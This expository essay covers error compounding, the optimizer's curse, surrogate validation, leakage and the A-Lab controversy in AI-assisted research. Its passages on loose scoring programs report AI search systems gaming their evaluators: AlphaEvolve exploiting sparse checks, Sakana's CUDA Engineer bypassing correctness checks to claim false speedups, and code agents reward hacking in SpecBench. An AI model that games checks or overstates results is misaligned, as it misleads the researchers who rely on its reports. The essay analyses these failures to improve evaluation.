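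No surrogate can predict where each eddy in a turbulent flow will be far into the future, but many users only need averages, such as how much energy the large and small eddies carry. Yang and Xue (2026), in *Autoregressive One-Step Generative Modeling for Dynamical System Forecasting*, point out that small biases in fine detail can make even these averages drift when a solver reuses its own output. They train their model on windows of several time steps and penalise it when the changes between those steps have the wrong size. On two turbulent flows, this kept the long-run statistics closer to the truth than ordinary neural solvers did. Averages can be right even when every individual forecast behind them is wrong, so whether such a surrogate is good enough depends on whether the next step of the research uses the averages or the individual forecasts.

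### Chains of steps that are right or wrong

Many research steps either succeed or fail, so they have no error size to put into the recurrence. For example, an agent may load the wrong data file or forget to exclude the training questions from the test. The usual model for such steps is a chain in which one mistake spoils the result. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, a chain of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time.

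If a check after every step catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 90% of the time. The errors in the other 10% of runs are all ones that the check missed, so the check can't distinguish those runs from the correct ones.

The success rate also depends on how many of the errors are silent. If half of all errors are silent and the check repairs all the others, the success rate rises only to 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. Improving the check for visible errors would not raise it further, because the remaining errors are all silent.

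Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around and calculate how long a chain can be before its chance of success falls to some level *s*. The answer is

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

If each step has a 99% chance of success, the chance that the whole chain succeeds falls to 50% after 69 steps. At 99.9% per step, this takes 693 steps. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the chain about ten times as long, so a model that seems only slightly better on short tests may be able to do much longer tasks. The length of the chain depends just as much on the required level of success. At 99% per step, a user who needs 90% reliability can allow only ten steps, and one who needs 99% can allow only one.

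The formula rests on two assumptions. The first is that every step has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. In practice errors may cluster, for example because some tasks are harder or because several steps rely on the same faulty file. Suppose half of all runs never contain an error and the other half have a 2% error rate per step. The average error rate is still 1%, but about 57% of 100-step runs succeed instead of 37%. The errors are concentrated in the error-prone runs, which average two each.

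The other assumption is that the agent never corrects itself. This is too pessimistic for visible errors, because a crash or a score of 140% prompts the agent to look for the cause. It is much closer to the truth for silent errors, which give the agent no reason to recheck its work.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the chance of success stays the same from step to step. They chose a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge, so that any failure would come from carrying out the steps. They gave the model a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

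The first experiment tested models of 4 to 32 billion parameters that had to answer directly, without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Within 15 turns, even the best model's chance of having made no errors fell below 50%. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

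There were two likely explanations. The conversation was getting longer, and language models often do worse with long inputs. It also contained more and more of the model's own wrong answers. To separate the two effects, the team replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Any loss of accuracy with an error-free history would come from length alone, and any further loss as the share of errors rose would come from the errors.

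Both explanations were correct. When the history contained no errors, larger models handled long tasks better, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100. But even these models became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it arises because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

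Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, were largely unaffected by self-conditioning. The reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when the entire history was wrong as when it was correct. The team suggests that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, may weaken the tendency to continue whatever came before. Another possible reason is that the software removed the working from earlier turns, and the models did not refer to their earlier answers in the new working. Deleting the earlier turns also reduced self-conditioning in ordinary models, while telling them to verify their answers did not fully solve it.

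This is good news for research agents, most of which now run on reasoning models, but freedom from self-conditioning means only that old errors do not make new ones more likely. The old errors still carry forward. The accuracy measure counts a step as correct if the model adds the new number correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so a correct step can still produce a wrong total. In the recurrence this is the case *L* = 1, where an old error passes through each step unchanged. A research agent also cannot delete its history, because later steps need the earlier results.

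The experiment used a very simple task. Doing well on it is necessary for long research projects but far from sufficient, because real projects offer many possible actions and may have several correct ways to proceed. But Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including GAIA, the benchmark of agents on multi-step tasks. They describe their results as observations about 2025 models, which further training could change.

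### Time horizons and steps that nobody can score

Models have improved quickly since then. The best-known measure of that improvement is the time horizon, which the evaluation group METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR estimated it by timing skilled people on a large set of tasks and having AI models attempt the same tasks. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. METR's original plot showed horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. The update that Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026 adds much longer tasks and shows some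 abilities still growing exponentially.

In the chain model, doubling the time horizon means halving the rate of uncorrected errors per step, which would greatly improve research agents. But a time horizon is the length of task at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, and that success rate is far too low for a result that other studies will build on. If failures came at a constant rate, a model with a ten-hour horizon would reach 90% reliability only on tasks of about an hour and a half, and 99% only on tasks of about nine minutes. Real failures do not come at a constant rate, so these figures show only roughly how much the required success rate matters.

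Measuring a time horizon also requires that somebody can score the task. Newsroom America describes two tasks from METR's update that call for more judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks, but the two results above show that good performance on software does not automatically carry over to tasks that need more judgement.

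A plausible reason for the difference is that developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, because the training needs many reliable scores. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an acceleration on three measures concentrated in those two fields and warns that it may not extend to work that is harder to check.

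Research projects mix steps that a computer can check with steps that depend on judgement, such as deciding whether a test measures honesty. Suppose a project has 90 checkable steps, each with a success rate of 99.99%, and ten judgement steps, each with a success rate of 90%. The project succeeds about 35% of the time. Making all the checkable steps perfect would raise this by less than half a percentage point, while raising the judgement steps to 99% would bring it to about 90%. In a real project nobody knows the success rate of the judgement steps, because estimating it requires a set of such decisions with known right answers.

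## Why searching on an approximation selects its errors

In the chains described so far, an error passed to the next step whether it made the result look better or worse. Research agents also choose between results. An agent may try a hundred methods, designs or programs, score each one with a surrogate that takes little compute, and keep the one with the highest score. An option can come first because it is good or because its score is too high, so the winner's score is more likely to be too high than any other option's. A surrogate can therefore be accurate on average and badly wrong about the one option that people use.

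Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove that a surrogate with an almost perfect R² can still make the worst possible choice, because R² averages over all the options. If a surrogate predicts 9,999 designs almost exactly but gives its top score to the worst design, R² stays close to 1, and an agent that builds the top-ranked design builds the worst one. Conversely, a surrogate that adds 1,000 to every true value has a very poor R² but always picks the best design.

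A winner's score can be too high because of luck in a noisy test, because someone used the surrogate outside the range of its data, or because the scoring program has a gap in its rules. The three causes often occur together, but they need different remedies.

### The optimizer's curse

Economists first studied the effect of luck in auctions, where they call it the winner's curse. When several companies bid for the same oil field, the winner is usually the one that overestimated its value the most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review in which the average winning bid in classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00 was $10.01. Groups of three or four bidders made some profit, while groups of six or seven lost money.

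*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect for a single person who compares several options. In its simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate of their value is right on average and has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. But the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option will overestimate its value by 0.85 on average.

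The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the best option is more often picked for its true value. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the chance of picking the best option rises from 33% to 73%, and the expected disappointment falls to 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after a reader alerted them. The wrong figures looked plausible because they also fell as the options moved apart. The simulation's results were correct only for three equal options, the one case with a well-known answer.

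Now suppose an agent tests 150 methods for making a model honest, and all of them are equally good, with a true score of 0.70. The test has noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, about what 230 yes-or-no questions would give. The highest of 150 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score is too high by about

2.65 × 0.03 ≈ 0.08

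The agent reports a method that scores 0.78, but a second test would give 0.70 on average. The gap would be about 0.05 if the agent had tested 10 methods and about 0.10 if it had tested 1,000. Adding an error bar of 0.03 to the winner's score would mislead readers further, because 0.03 is the noise for a method chosen before testing.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes overstating the winner's value from choosing the wrong option. Here the choice does no harm, since any of the other 149 methods would have been just as good. But the overstated score does harm if another agent later finds a method that truly scores 0.75 and rejects it because the archive already lists one at 0.78.

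### How much of the lead is real

Real methods differ in quality, and then part of the winner's lead is real. Let *τ* be the standard deviation of true quality among the methods and *σ* the standard deviation of the noise. The scores then have a variance of *τ*² + *σ*², of which *τ*² comes from real differences. If both quality and noise follow bell curves, the best estimate of a method's true lead over the average is its measured lead multiplied by

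*τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²)

Statisticians call this correction shrinkage. When *τ* and *σ* are equal, the factor is one half, so the correction removes half of the apparent gain. For 150 methods and noise of 0.03, the formula gives the following averages.

| Spread of true quality (*τ*) | Winner's measured lead | Winner's real lead | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.080 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.084 | 0.008 | 10% |
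| 0.03 | 0.112 | 0.056 | 50% |
| 0.06 | 0.178 | 0.142 | 80% |

The measured leads in the first two rows are almost the same, so the agent can't tell from the winner's score alone whether the search found anything. It also needs the noise variance *σ*², which it can estimate by testing some methods twice. It can then subtract *σ*² from the variance of the scores to get *τ*². With only 150 methods, even this estimate would barely distinguish the first row from the second.

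If every method has the same noise, shrinkage multiplies every lead by the same factor, so it corrects the size of the claimed leads without changing the ranking. Leads measured on fewer test questions shrink more, which can change the ranking. Smith and Winkler used this kind of correction, according to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). Companies that run many experiments on their users also have a practical reason to use it. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, evaluated a version at Meta and found that it reduced the bias more than existing methods did.

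Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the winner's curse in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instructions, tested them on a small set of questions, and adopted the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang also tested the models on 600 questions that the loop never used. After the first round, most rewrites made the model worse. When the small set had 16 questions, 1% to 51% of the best rewrite's lead over the others was real, depending on the model and task.

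The loops reused the same small set in every round, as most such systems do. By the end of the main experiment, the loops' own scores were 13 to 20 points above their accuracy on the 600 questions. When the set had 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Shrinkage removed most of the average error from the reported gains, but individual settings were still off by up to 8.5 points. The shrinkage formula assumes that the chance errors in the candidates' scores are independent, but these errors were partly shared because all the candidates answered the same questions.

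### Searches that leave the data

A surrogate can also overrate the winner when there is no noise. Suppose a model's honesty depends on the strength *x* of some training, and the true relation is 2*x* − *x*². Honesty rises until *x* = 1 and then falls. A laboratory has tried only strengths between 0 and 0.5, where the curve is almost straight, and fits a straight line. Within that range the line is off by at most about 0.04, and its R² is 0.99. An agent that looks for the highest prediction will choose the largest *x* it is allowed to use. At *x* = 2 the line predicts 3.04, while the true value is 0, the same as with no training. More measurements between 0 and 0.5 would not help, because the error lies outside that range.

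This problem arises in offline model-based optimization, where engineers have measured results for a fixed set of past designs, such as DNA sequences or robot bodies, and cannot run new experiments during the search. They fit a surrogate model to the data, then change a design step by step in whatever direction raises the model's prediction. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) describes how errors build up as this search moves away from the data.

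*Design-Bench* (2022), a standard set of test problems for these methods, deliberately requires the search to go beyond the training data. As *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (2024) explains, the surrogate is trained on only the worst 40%, 50% or 60% of the known designs, and the search has to find better ones. The surrogate's score is a poor guide to when to stop searching, since it can keep rising after the true quality has begun to fall. Design-Bench used a fixed number of steps and left a better stopping rule to future work. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) concludes that the main source of error is the mismatch between the training data and the designs near the optimum. Fitting the existing data more closely does little to reduce this error.

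Ma and Zhao tested surrogates on three problems for which they knew the true value of every option. One problem used a table of 15,625 small neural networks and their measured accuracy. From random pools of these networks, they picked the one that a linear surrogate predicted would be most accurate. The prediction for that network was more than two accuracy points too high in 95% of pools of 100 networks and in every pool of 1,000.

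On a second problem, two fits of the same kind of linear surrogate overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of randomly chosen options, so they would have looked equally good in an ordinary accuracy check. When each was used to pick from 1,000 options, one never overrated its pick and the other always did. The result depended on whether the overrated options were near the top of the ranking, and a random sample contains few options from there.

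Wider searches do not always give worse results. For random forests, the share of overrated picks fell towards zero as the pools grew, probably because a random forest averages results it has already seen and so cannot predict anything better than the best of them. In *Regulatory DNA sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the surrogate's predictions kept rising further above the reference score, as theory would suggest, but the simple step-by-step search still produced good DNA sequences. The researchers suspect that something about their data made the problem easier, but they leave the question open.

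### Loose scoring programs

A scoring program can measure something exactly and still leave out part of what its author wanted. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, shows how a search finds such gaps. A language model writes many variants of a program, a scoring program written by the user rates them, and the next round starts from the best ones. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. The system matched the best known result on most of them and beat it on several.

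The team also saw what it calls a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem. Some flaws came from approximations. For example, a problem may require a function to stay above zero everywhere, while the scoring program checks only a finite number of points. A function that dips below zero between those points then gets a high score even though it breaks the requirement. Other flaws appeared when the set-up relied on answers from a cheap and unreliable language model. In some problems, the search also drifted towards trivial solutions that were valid but useless, until the team designed a better scoring program.

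A researcher could use the same loose check for years without trouble, because few functions that people write down dip between the points. A search tries thousands of candidates and keeps whatever scores highest, so it can find even very rare exceptions without any intention to deceive.

The Japanese company Sakana AI published such errors as results in February 2025, when it announced the AI CUDA Engineer. The system used language models and evolutionary search to rewrite kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on a GPU. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports the company's claim that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster. Outsiders who tested the kernels could not confirm this. By 24 February Sakana had admitted that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the check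 for correct answers. The system had also found other loopholes in the test tasks, and the company apologised. Before the announcement, Sakana had caught the system reusing results from an earlier run and had thrown out some of its scores, but it had missed the other exploits.

*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), Sakana's revised paper, measures how much such loopholes matter. On 200 tasks from the standard KernelBench benchmark, Sakana's new system appeared to make code 3.13 times faster on average. Removing the tasks with known flaws lowered the average to 1.49. Some invalid kernels had shown speedups of 50 to 120 times. If the 3.13 is an arithmetic mean, one false speedup of 100 adds about 0.5 to it, so three or four could account for the whole difference.

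Errors of this kind collect at the top of a ranking. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) therefore checked the fastest kernels first when it compared its own results with Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, a reviewer program examined the fastest kernel that had passed the original tests. If that kernel gamed the task, the program rejected it and examined the next fastest, continuing until it found an acceptable one.

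Longer searches can find more loopholes. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier study that *SpecBench* (2026) reprints, gave agents a score to improve and hid a more realistic test from them. In 73.8% of the KernelBench runs and 46.8% of the runs on a set of algorithm problems, the visible score improved and the hidden one did not. The share of such runs rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The study counts all these runs as reward hacking, though some may reflect luck or code that fitted the visible test cases too closely.

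### What the remedies cost

The cheapest remedy is to test the winner again. Whether this works depends on why the score was too high.

| Cause of the high score | Result of a new test with the same scorer | What reveals the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in a noisy test | falls back to the true value on average | new test data |
| Surrogate used outside its data | still too high | the reference method |
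| Gap in the scoring program | still too high | a stricter scoring program |

For the 150 honesty methods, testing the winner on 230 new questions would add less than 1% to the work and remove the expected error of 0.08. The new score would still have noise of 0.03. Reducing that to 0.005, enough to detect a difference of one or two points, would take about 8,400 questions. The new questions also can't be used to choose the winner. If the agent retests the top five methods and reports the best new score, the optimizer's curse will inflate that score by about 0.035 on average if the five are equally good.

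Hu and Tang retested the first and final instructions from their 16-question loops on 64 unused questions, which took a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many real gains. Retesting did not clearly improve the search itself. Loops that chose a rewrite on half the questions and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points below loops that took the best score, though this difference could be chance.

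A biased model can overstate the benefit of a decision even when it is fitted to new data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers from *Management Science* that used data to improve decisions. All but two estimated the benefit with a fitted model. Some researchers split their data, fitting one model to choose the decisions and another to evaluate them. This removes the effect of luck, but both models can have the same bias. In a simulation of assigning refugees to cities, designed so that no assignment could do better than a random one, the usual method still estimated that employment rose by about 60%.

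Another remedy is to penalise uncertainty. Suppose a surrogate predicts 0.78 ± 0.05 for one design and 0.75 ± 0.01 for another. If the agent subtracts twice the uncertainty, the designs score 0.68 and 0.73, so it picks the second. *ROOT* (2025) describes several methods that lower a surrogate's predictions far from its data. But the agent then also passes over unfamiliar designs that really are better, and finding those may be the purpose of the search. The surrogate's estimate of its own uncertainty can also be wrong. Ma and Zhao trained two deliberately cautious surrogates with the same recipe. One surrogate's picks met the predicted minimum, while the other's fell short of it in 30% of searches over 100 options.

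One recommendation is to test the whole selection procedure. The researcher draws a random pool, lets the surrogate pick from it, measures only the pick with the reference method, and repeats this about 120 times. In a search for neural networks, screening with a surrogate tested this way found networks in the top 1% with one twenty-fifth as many reference measurements as random search. Including the test and the surrogate's training, the saving was 14-fold for a project that needs 100 designs, and the method broke even after about four. The result applies only to that surrogate on that problem, so a laboratory has to repeat the test whenever it retrains the surrogate or changes the kind of options it searches.

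Exact scoring, where possible, removes the loopholes. In a finite version of geometry, AlphaEvolve found new constructions of Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. Other AI systems proved one three-dimensional construction correct and translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proofs in four and five dimensions were too hard for the Lean system of the time, and mathematicians checked them by hand.

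For GPU code, Lange and colleagues built a stricter benchmark with varied inputs and several ways of measuring speed. Compiling a kernel for such a test takes at least a minute, so they first used language models to discard bad candidates. These filters were right 73% to 82% of the time. Their mistakes mostly eliminated good candidates, because everything they let through still had to pass the test on real hardware. Honesty has no exact scoring program that could provide a similar check.

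### Real gains and false ones

Searching on approximations works despite the optimizer's curse. In the example with *τ* = *σ* = 0.03, the winner is truly 0.056 better than the average method, so an agent that wants the best method should still take it. The mistake is to report the measured lead of 0.112. AlphaEvolve's improved constructions are correct regardless of any flaws the search exploited, and on Lange and colleagues' stricter benchmark, some kernels still ran up to 2.5 times faster than the standard code.

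Sometimes most of the apparent gain is false. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a program that improves a language model's instructions, using 16 questions to choose the best version. On a task where the starting instructions were poor, the apparent gain was 38.8 points and the real gain was 19.2. On banking queries, the apparent gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2, which is within the noise. When GEPA started from its own best earlier instructions, the apparent gain was 25 points on both tasks, and the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1.

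The shrinkage formula suggests why good starting points are harder to improve on. Once the easy improvements are gone, the remaining candidates differ less in true quality but the noise stays the same, so luck accounts for more of the winner's lead. A research agent that keeps the run with the best test score has the same problem, which gets worse as its field matures.

Exploitation of the scoring program does not have to grow in the same way. *SpecBench* found more of it in longer searches, but *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) found less in later generations of agents that rewrote their own software. The researchers kept the score that selected the agents separate from the scores the agents worked to improve. They then tested the agents on 38 GPU-programming cases from outside the selection process, and the share with exploits fell over the generations. They could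 not tell which rewrites caused the decline.

A gain can also be real even when the estimate of it is invalid. Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to two teams whose refugee studies had reported employment gains of 22% to 75%. One team then re-estimated the benefit without a predictive model and showed that its method did improve employment.

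## When an approximation is tested against the wrong thing

Checking a surrogate against its reference method works only if the comparison is fair and the test resembles how people will use the result. An approximation can pass because it was compared with a weak alternative, because test answers leaked into its training data, because the check shares an assumption with the prediction, or because the test was much smaller than the real task. These errors are hard to spot because the approximation has already done well on a test.

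### Weak rivals

Engineers describe flowing air and water with partial differential equations, which relate how a quantity such as pressure varies in space to how it changes in time. Standard solvers approximate the answer on a grid, and since about 2016 researchers have trained neural networks to do this faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, searched for every article that both used machine learning to solve a fluid mechanics equation and compared its speed with that of a standard solver. Of the 82 they found, 76 claimed that machine learning did better.

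McGreivy and Hakim judged each comparison by two rules. The first is to compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard solver also runs faster if the user accepts a coarser grid, but many researchers timed it at the high accuracy they had needed for their training data and compared that time with a less accurate network's. Suppose a solver for a two-dimensional flow takes time steps in proportion to its grid spacing. On a grid eight times coarser, it has 1/64 as many grid points and takes 1/8 as many steps, so it does 1/512 of the work. Comparing the two runs without matching their accuracy would show a 512-fold speedup, even though both use the same solver.

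The second rule is to compare the approximation with an efficient solver for the same equation. A good standard method can be orders of magnitude faster than a poor one, and even specialists find it hard to predict which method will be fastest on a given problem.

Of the 76 articles, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule. McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons, mostly from highly cited articles, with a stronger standard solver. In nine of the ten, this solver was at least 100 times faster than the original. The network lost to the stronger solver in seven cases and kept a smaller lead in three.

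| Equation | Original claim for the network | Result against a stronger solver |
|---|---|---|
| Advection (a substance carried along by a flow) | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' equation (a simple model of shock waves) | up to 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Poisson's equation (used to compute pressure) | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |
| Two-dimensional incompressible flow | up to 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |

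In the last row, the original baseline ran on a 64-by-64 grid. The replacement used a 7-by-7 grid and fitted a small curved surface inside each cell instead of storing a single value. The network was still seven times faster, which may be useful, but would not justify the same plans as a thousandfold speedup.

One of these networks achieved speedups of 40 to 80 times on turbulent flow, according to its developers, but McGreivy and Hakim found that it was slightly slower than a stronger solver when they compared the two on a GPU. Dresdner and colleagues had already found similar results on a different kind of processor.

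The 79% is one team's judgement, though McGreivy and Hakim counted any article they were unsure about as passing. Their search ended in April 2023 and left out weather and climate models, solid mechanics and quantum mechanics, so the figure does not apply to surrogates in general. It is also weak evidence of how accurate the networks were, because the error is in the claimed speedup. An agent that picked a surrogate for its claimed speedup could end up with one that is both slower and less accurate than the standard solver.

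An agent that surveys the literature would also see few of the failures. McGreivy and Hakim compared the 76 articles with 60 about physics-informed neural networks, which researchers know to be slower than standard solvers at this task. The speed comparison appeared in the abstract of 80% of the 76 articles, but only 8% of the 60.

### Leaked answers

Researchers usually test a model on data they held back from training, as crystallographers do for the free R factor. Leakage occurs when information from the held-back data reaches the model during training. The model then does better on the test than it will in use, and comparing it with a strong rival does not correct for this. For example, the same patient may appear in both the training data and the held-back data, or a forecasting model may train on events that happened after the ones it has to predict. A variable can also stand in for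 the answer, as a prescription for a blood-pressure drug does in a model that predicts high blood pressure.

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected published reports of leakage and found 294 affected papers in 17 fields. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. The totals show that leakage is widespread but not how often it occurs, because the list includes only reviews that found errors.

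Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is predicting civil wars. Political scientists had long used logistic regression, a simple formula that gives each variable, such as a country's income, a single weight. Several papers then reported that more complex methods, such as random forests, predicted wars far better.

A simplified example shows how leakage can produce such an advantage. Suppose a table has one row for each country and year, and many rows lack a figure for agricultural exports. A program fills each gap with the typical value for rows with the same outcome, say 12% of national income for years in which a war began and 20% for peaceful years. If it does this before the researchers set aside their test rows, an export figure of exactly 12% in a test row reveals the outcome. A random forest can learn to detect that exact value. Logistic regression has only one weight for exports, so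 it gains much less from the leak.

Muchlinski and colleagues, who published the first of these papers, filled in missing values in their training and test data together. Two later papers reused the filled-in data set, so the same mistake produced the same false advantage in all three. A fourth paper used variables that stood in for the outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan corrected these errors in a reanalysis, reported in their 2022 preprint, and found that the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

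The results did not reveal the leak because a good model would also have scored high on the test. Scoring the model again on the same held-back rows would have given the same result. To find the error, someone had to trace how those rows were produced.

### Stacked approximations in the A-Lab

In November 2023, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and Google DeepMind reported that a robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new inorganic compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*). Each reported success depended on several approximations in a row.

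The first was a calculation of stability. Density functional theory, an approximate form of quantum mechanics, estimates the energy of a crystal at absolute zero. A compound is considered stable, or "on the convex hull", if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy. The team took compounds on or very near the hull from the Materials Project, a database of such calculations, and checked them against a similar database from Google DeepMind.

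In these databases every atom has a fixed place, because the calculation cannot handle a fraction of an atom. But in many real crystals, two elements share the same positions more or less at random. Chemists call such a crystal disordered, and it can have the same composition as an ordered one.

To find new targets, the team excluded materials listed in a catalogue of known crystals, in a handbook, or in a collection of recipes extracted from more than 24,000 publications. Models trained on published recipes then chose the ingredients and the temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and measured how it scattered X-rays. This measurement produces a pattern of peaks whose positions and heights depend on the crystal structure.

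A neural network compared this pattern with simulated ones and estimated which compounds the sample contained. A second program then performed Rietveld refinement, adjusting the details of the proposed structures until their calculated pattern fitted the measured one as closely as possible. If less than half of the sample was the target, another algorithm suggested a new recipe.

The simulated pattern for each target came from the computed structure whose existence the laboratory was trying to confirm. A good match showed that the sample resembled the prediction but did not rule out a known compound that fit equally well.

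*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the published patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The A-Lab team had classed 36 samples as full successes, meaning that the target made up more than half of the product. The reanalysis found at least one of four problems in 35 of them.

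| Problem | Samples affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit to the X-ray pattern was clearly wrong | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit was not the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms were ordered as predicted | 24 |
| The compound was already in the catalogue | 3 |

One of the samples was a magnesium nickel oxide, Mg₃NiO₄. If the metals had been in the fixed places that the database predicted, the pattern would have had an extra peak at an angle of about 21 degrees, and it had none. It matched a well-known family of crystals instead, in which magnesium and nickel share their positions at random. In this family the size of the repeating unit changes steadily with the composition, from 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 for pure nickel oxide. The sample measured 4.203, so the share of nickel was

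(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26

This is very close to the quarter the recipe called for. The robots had mixed the right ingredients in the right proportions and made a material that chemists had studied for years.

A careful reader of the diffraction pattern could see the difference for Mg₃NiO₄, but not for a compound of tin, antimony, lead and oxygen. The ordered and disordered versions of that compound have almost identical patterns, so even a perfect fit could not have shown which one had been made. Leeman and colleagues chose the known version because it explains the data without a new material.

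Gerbrand Ceder, one of the laboratory's leaders, replied to early criticism in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, Ceder accepted that a human could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. Ceder also provided more data to support the claim that the A-Lab had made the reported compounds.

In their *Author Correction* of January 2026, Szymanski and colleagues wrote that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The paper was originally titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, but its title now ends in "inorganic materials". The team removed one compound that was in the training data by mistake and refitted the patterns of the other 40 by hand. After this peer-reviewed reanalysis, they confirmed 36 compounds and classed four as inconclusive, which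 gives a corrected success rate of 36 out of 57.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as success. The corrected paper counts a disordered version of a target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues ask whether the material is new. The A-Lab may therefore be good at making a powder of a specified composition without having discovered anything. The two sides also disagree about the evidence, since the A-Lab team says its manual fits work only when they include the target.

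Later work supports the criticism about disorder. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (Yamazaki, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses the symmetry of a predicted crystal to search for known disordered versions of it. Together, the program and the earlier manual search found such versions for 22 of 35 reported A-Lab successes, including three that Leeman and colleagues had missed.

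In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tested the first link of the chain directly. They chose 34 compounds that databases list as stable or nearly so, melted the ingredients together, and checked the products against both ordered and disordered structures. Only three formed a predicted ordered structure and were entirely new. Ten were disordered versions of the prediction, and most of the rest were mixtures of other compounds or gave patterns that the team could not identify.

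These numbers apply to one method of synthesis, and a different method might have made some of the missing compounds. The value of computed stability as a guide to synthesis can also vary from reliable to nearly useless depending on the chemical family. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite a group that attempted 16 predicted compounds from a single, well-understood family and made 15 of them in the predicted structure. Another group attempted 15 sulfides and selenides and made none.

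A filter that takes little compute might have caught many of the disordered cases in advance. Di Gianluca and colleagues used an existing model that estimates the probability of disorder from the chemical formula alone. It estimated a probability of 18% to 20% for the three new compounds and more than 50% for nine of the ten that came out disordered.

### Small experiments and large models

A result may hold only at the size where it was tested, even if the test used a strong baseline, clean data and an independent check. Developers of language models can't try many designs at full size, so they train a series of small models and fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts how the best design changes as the amount of computation grows.

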